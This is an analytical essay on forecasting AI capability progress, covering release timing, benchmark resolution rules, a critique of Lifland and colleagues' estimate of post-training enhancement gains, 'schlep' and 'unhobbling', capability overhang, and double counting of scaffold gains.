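Release frequency can distort a trend even if every model comes out the day it is finished. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) tracked eight leading companies on 24 benchmarks and found that a company advanced on a benchmark about every 3.4 months on average. Development continues between releases, but public results don't reflect it until the next model comes out. If a company releases a model every six months, its best public model is three months old on an average day. If it starts releasing one every two months, the average age falls to one month, which reduces the average lag between public results and the underlying work by two months.

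That gain is small and, spread over two years, makes progress look about 9% faster (24/22). But frequent releases also put more points on the recent part of a chart, so a fitted curve gives that part more weight.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for this by preparing the same data in four ways:

- **Records on release:** one point for every model that beat all earlier ones, dated to its release.
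- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- **Daily maximum:** the best available score on each day, which stays flat until a better model appears.
- **Daily interpolation:** a straight line between one record and the next, so that a burst of releases doesn't by itself look like faster progress.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each version and tested how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

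Release frequency is a poor explanation for the acceleration. Epoch's check doesn't test whether developers are waiting less time before releasing models, because all four versions start from release dates and would shift together. But the wait would have to shrink implausibly fast. It would have to fall by nine months over an 18-month period to double the apparent speed, and by twelve months to triple it.

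The fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, though there was only about a year of earlier data to compare. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so a forecaster shouldn't assume the same speed-up in other areas.

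### "Announced" and "publicly available"

To resolve a forecasting question, someone must decide the answer under rules written in advance. Staged releases make this harder because the answer can depend on which stage the question refers to. OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 that understands images in March 2023. By 31 August, the public could give GPT-4 an image through Bing, but ChatGPT subscribers could not do so in ChatGPT until 25 days later.

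Forecasts of scores also depend on whether a company's announcement counts or the public must have access to the model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it didn't release the model until April 2025. A question about whether an AI system would reach 25% by the end of 2024 resolves as yes under the first rule and no under the second. Two forecasters with the same view of the technology could therefore give dates about four months apart if they used different rules.

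The prediction market *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* was to resolve on the score that OpenAI claimed after release, not the earlier 25.2%. If OpenAI gave several scores for different computing budgets, the highest would count, and the model could use Python and the web. At one point traders gave only a 6% chance to a score below 30%, so they expected the released model to do better than the announced one. They were forecasting the effects of four more months of work, and possibly a larger computing budget, as well as the ability of the model itself.

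Even careful rules for resolving forecasts leave gaps. In the comments on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, traders asked what would happen if AI Digest, which ran the survey *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), reported a score from a system that its own rules excluded, and whether later changes to the problem set would matter. OpenAI also announced o3 while people were still submitting forecasts to the survey, so only the later respondents knew about the model, although nobody outside OpenAI and its testers could use it yet.

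A good forecasting question should specify who must have access, whose measurement counts, which tools are allowed, and the computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that the same weights reached a sixfold longer time horizon with a larger token budget, so leaving the budget unspecified can change the answer more than waiting half a year for a new model would.

### A forecast of gains to fixed models

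After a model's weights are released or stolen, the model can keep improving outside its developer's control as people apply new techniques to the same weights. Release dates are of little use for predicting how much it will improve. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this trend for the risk assessments of SaferAI, a non-profit. They measured it in compute-equivalent gain and built on the survey by Davidson and colleagues.

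Their method has four steps:

1. They took the gain of each technique from published papers and lowered it to fit an imagined average task. A technique that helps with only one of five important kinds of task counts for roughly a fifth. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that uses a web browser, a gain of 20 on question answering became 8, because it helps somewhat with other tasks too.
2. They combined techniques of the same type. Each new gain gets an exponent between 0 and 1, their guess at how well it adds to the earlier ones. RETRO, which retrieves similar text, overlaps heavily with WebGPT, so its gain of 2 gets an exponent of 0.2, and the total for tools becomes 8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 9. Toolformer then brings it to 9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16.
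3. They combined the five types. They sorted the totals from largest to smallest and discounted each more heavily than the one before, using a constant M.
4. They repeated this for successive dates and fitted a line.

The formula in the third step is

G = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

With M = 0.6, the line rises by one order of magnitude per year, meaning that new techniques would improve a fixed model each year by as much as using ten times the compute to train it. Lifland and colleagues call M arbitrary and ask readers not to take the slope too seriously.

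Their own numbers show why. By October 2023 the totals stood at 169 for better data, 161 for choosing between solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. With M = 0.6 they combine to

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000.

With M = 0.3, the same five totals give only about 1,240. Lifland and colleagues consider values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible.

| M | Slope, in orders of magnitude per year | Combined gain by October 2023 |
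|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | about 1,240 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | about 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | about 45,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | about 2.4 million |

Every row uses the same evidence about techniques, but the result changes by a factor of about 2,000 depending on a guess about how well the techniques combine.

The total for better data also looks wrong. It jumps from 30 to 134 when Lifland and colleagues add a technique that they give an exponent of 0, which should leave the total unchanged. They show no step that explains the jump. If the total had stayed at 30 at that point, the final total would be about 38 rather than 169. The combined gain with M = 0.6 would then be about 19,000, less than half what it is with 169, though the choice of M still matters far more.

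A 45,000-fold gain is also hard to believe because it exceeds the estimated difference in training compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites estimates in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. Taken literally, the central forecast would mean that prompts, tools and fine-tuning could make GPT-2 more capable than GPT-4 without them. Lifland and colleagues consider this practically impossible for competitive programming and use it as an example of a ceiling on such gains, but their own central total is above that ceiling.

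The slope has other problems as a forecast for any single model. The papers tested different techniques on different models, and later techniques often used more computation, so part of the slope reflects that increase. Gains should also shrink as people run out of ways to improve the same weights. Lifland and colleagues expected some of these errors to cancel out, but had no experiments to confirm it. They recommended that later work track raw performance on specific tests instead. METR did roughly this and found that its scaffolds added about 8 percentage points to GPT-4's performance, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain every year.

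### Schlep and unhobbling

The case for large gains doesn't depend on this calculation. Ajeya Cotra, writing with Kelsey Piper on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, divided language model progress into scale and "schlep", a colloquial word for tedious work. Scale means more training compute and more efficient use of it. Schlep means writing better prompts, adding checks for errors, collecting specialised data for fine-tuning, connecting tools, and doing the ordinary software engineering that turns a model into a product.

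Cotra credited scale with most of the progress up to then. But she argued that language models would probably bring major economic change over the following decade even if nobody ever trained a model larger than GPT-4. She also thought agents built on GPT-4-level models could be much more useful five years later.

Her clearest example is ChatGPT. InstructGPT, built on the same basic technology, was already available to anyone who signed up for OpenAI's testing page, but few people outside research used it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months. This is good evidence that schlep increases use but weak evidence about ability, since the two products differed mainly in presentation and marketing.

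The five-year prediction is also hard to test. Once better models exist, almost nobody keeps improving products built on GPT-4, so we never see how good they could have become.

Aschenbrenner calls a similar idea "unhobbling". *Situational Awareness* says models have strong raw abilities that simple obstacles keep them from using, like a person who has to answer every mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Letting the model reason in writing removes that obstacle. His other examples include training on human feedback, scaffolds, tools and longer context windows. He expected these gains to be roughly as important as those from compute and better algorithms.

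Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" listed the ways in which models were still limited. They had no long-term memory, couldn't use a computer, mostly didn't think before answering, and couldn't work independently on a project for days. The list has held up very well as a forecast of what companies would add. Claude could operate a computer within months, reasoning models became standard, and OpenAI's dots keep working between conversations.

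The list was less accurate as a claim about existing models. GPT-4 as it stood in 2024 turned out to need more than a better program around it. Companies mostly removed these obstacles by training new weights, as Anthropic did for computer use.

Aschenbrenner's most ambitious estimate is of the gain from letting models think longer. He estimated that models could make good use of only hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and that a model able to use millions could apply about four orders of magnitude more computation to each problem. In experiments with the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play had replaced one order of magnitude of training. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more thinking would match the effect of more than three orders of magnitude more training, which he considered roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

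Nobody knows whether an exchange rate from a board game applies to office work or science. Longer reasoning brought large gains only after companies had trained models to reason at length. For models with that training, the measured gains are still substantial. McFadyen and colleagues found that using 20 times as many tokens made the time horizon six times longer. That is about 2.6 doublings, which equals ten months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, or 18 months if it doubles every seven.

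### Is the overhang large?

People who believe in a large capability overhang usually argue from history. Nobody knew most of what GPT-3 could do when OpenAI released it in 2020, and researchers published the method of asking for step-by-step reasoning only in January 2022. Companies now move to each new generation of models before fully exploring the last. They expect people to know much more in a few years about how to use today's models, and conclude that today's tests must understate what these models can do. If so, a model may already be past a danger threshold when a test first shows it getting close.

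The usual reply is that waiting for a new model gains more than improving an old one. Improving an old model takes skilled work, often for one narrow task, while six months later there is a new model that is better at almost everything. Companies also now train their models heavily on programming and other agent tasks, which should already bring out most of the ability that a scaffold could.

Both sides can find support in the results that Lifland and colleagues collected for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

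| Model | Alone | With the scaffold LATS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | about 79% | 94.4% |

GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 without it, so the older model had a large overhang on this test. But researchers published LATS in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, and it multiplied the cost of each answer by somewhere between 80 and 170. Anyone who had waited for GPT-4 would have had most of the improvement sooner and far more cheaply. LATS also improved GPT-4, so the newer model kept its lead.

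The premise that companies neglect their existing models is weaker than it used to be. It holds for old models, but for current ones even the companies' own programming scaffolds showed no clear advantage over METR's. Any remaining overhang is more likely in work where answers are hard to check, because companies have had less success training models for it. The overhang may also be large for users who will pay for far more computation than a normal customer.

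At Redwood's rate for 2025, waiting six months multiplies the time horizon by about 2.6, and at the historical rate by about 1.8. A scaffold is the better investment only if it produces a larger gain within those six months. Replacing one competent scaffold with another has seldom produced a gain near that size, although Starace's results for Claude Opus 4.7 show that it can matter a great deal on some tasks. A much larger token budget can produce a larger gain than waiting, but the same budget will also help the next model.

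A company choosing where to spend its money is usually better off waiting. Similarly, Aschenbrenner expected customers to take so long to fit each intermediate model into their business that a better model, which was easier to fit in, would arrive first. The economic effect might then come suddenly, in what he calls a "sonic boom".

The argument that people can wait for a better model is much less reassuring for safety. A tester has to say what the current model can do, and a better one next year doesn't help with that. Someone with stolen or open weights may have to improve the old model because they have no access to the next one. This is especially likely if the next model's developer restricts the most dangerous functions to approved users, as OpenAI did with Astra.

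### Counting the same gain twice

Trends in benchmark scores usually already include the gains from tools and scaffolds. METR, for example, tests each model after its developer has finished post-training, with tools and inside a scaffold. Forecasters sometimes add these gains again, which counts them twice. If complete systems improve tenfold in a year, and enhancements account for a factor of three of that, a forecaster who multiplies the trend by another three would wrongly predict a thirtyfold improvement.

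Lifland and colleagues separate three comparisons: new models with new enhancements, new models with old enhancements, and an old model with new enhancements. Only the third describes a model whose weights are open or stolen. Most published charts show the first, which already includes gains from enhancements, so a forecast based on it doesn't need to add them.

A forecaster who takes one rate of progress from Aschenbrenner's examples of algorithmic efficiency and another from his examples of unhobbling may count some post-training progress twice. He counts an improvement as algorithmic efficiency if it produces a better base model for the same compute, and as unhobbling if it brings out abilities the base model already had. To show how fast algorithms improve, he cites a roughly thousandfold fall in the cost of scoring about 50% on a mathematics benchmark. The expensive system at the start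 of that comparison, Google's Minerva, generated 64 answers to each problem and submitted the most common one. The cheap model at the end didn't need to do this, perhaps partly because of better post-training. He separately lists GPT-4's rise from about 50% to 72% on the same benchmark as unhobbling.

A forecast can also overstate the gains after release by starting from too low a score. Aschenbrenner cites METR's results for GPT-4 as a rise from 5% to nearly 40%, but the 5% is the base model's score. The forecast should start from the roughly 20% scored by the version OpenAI released.
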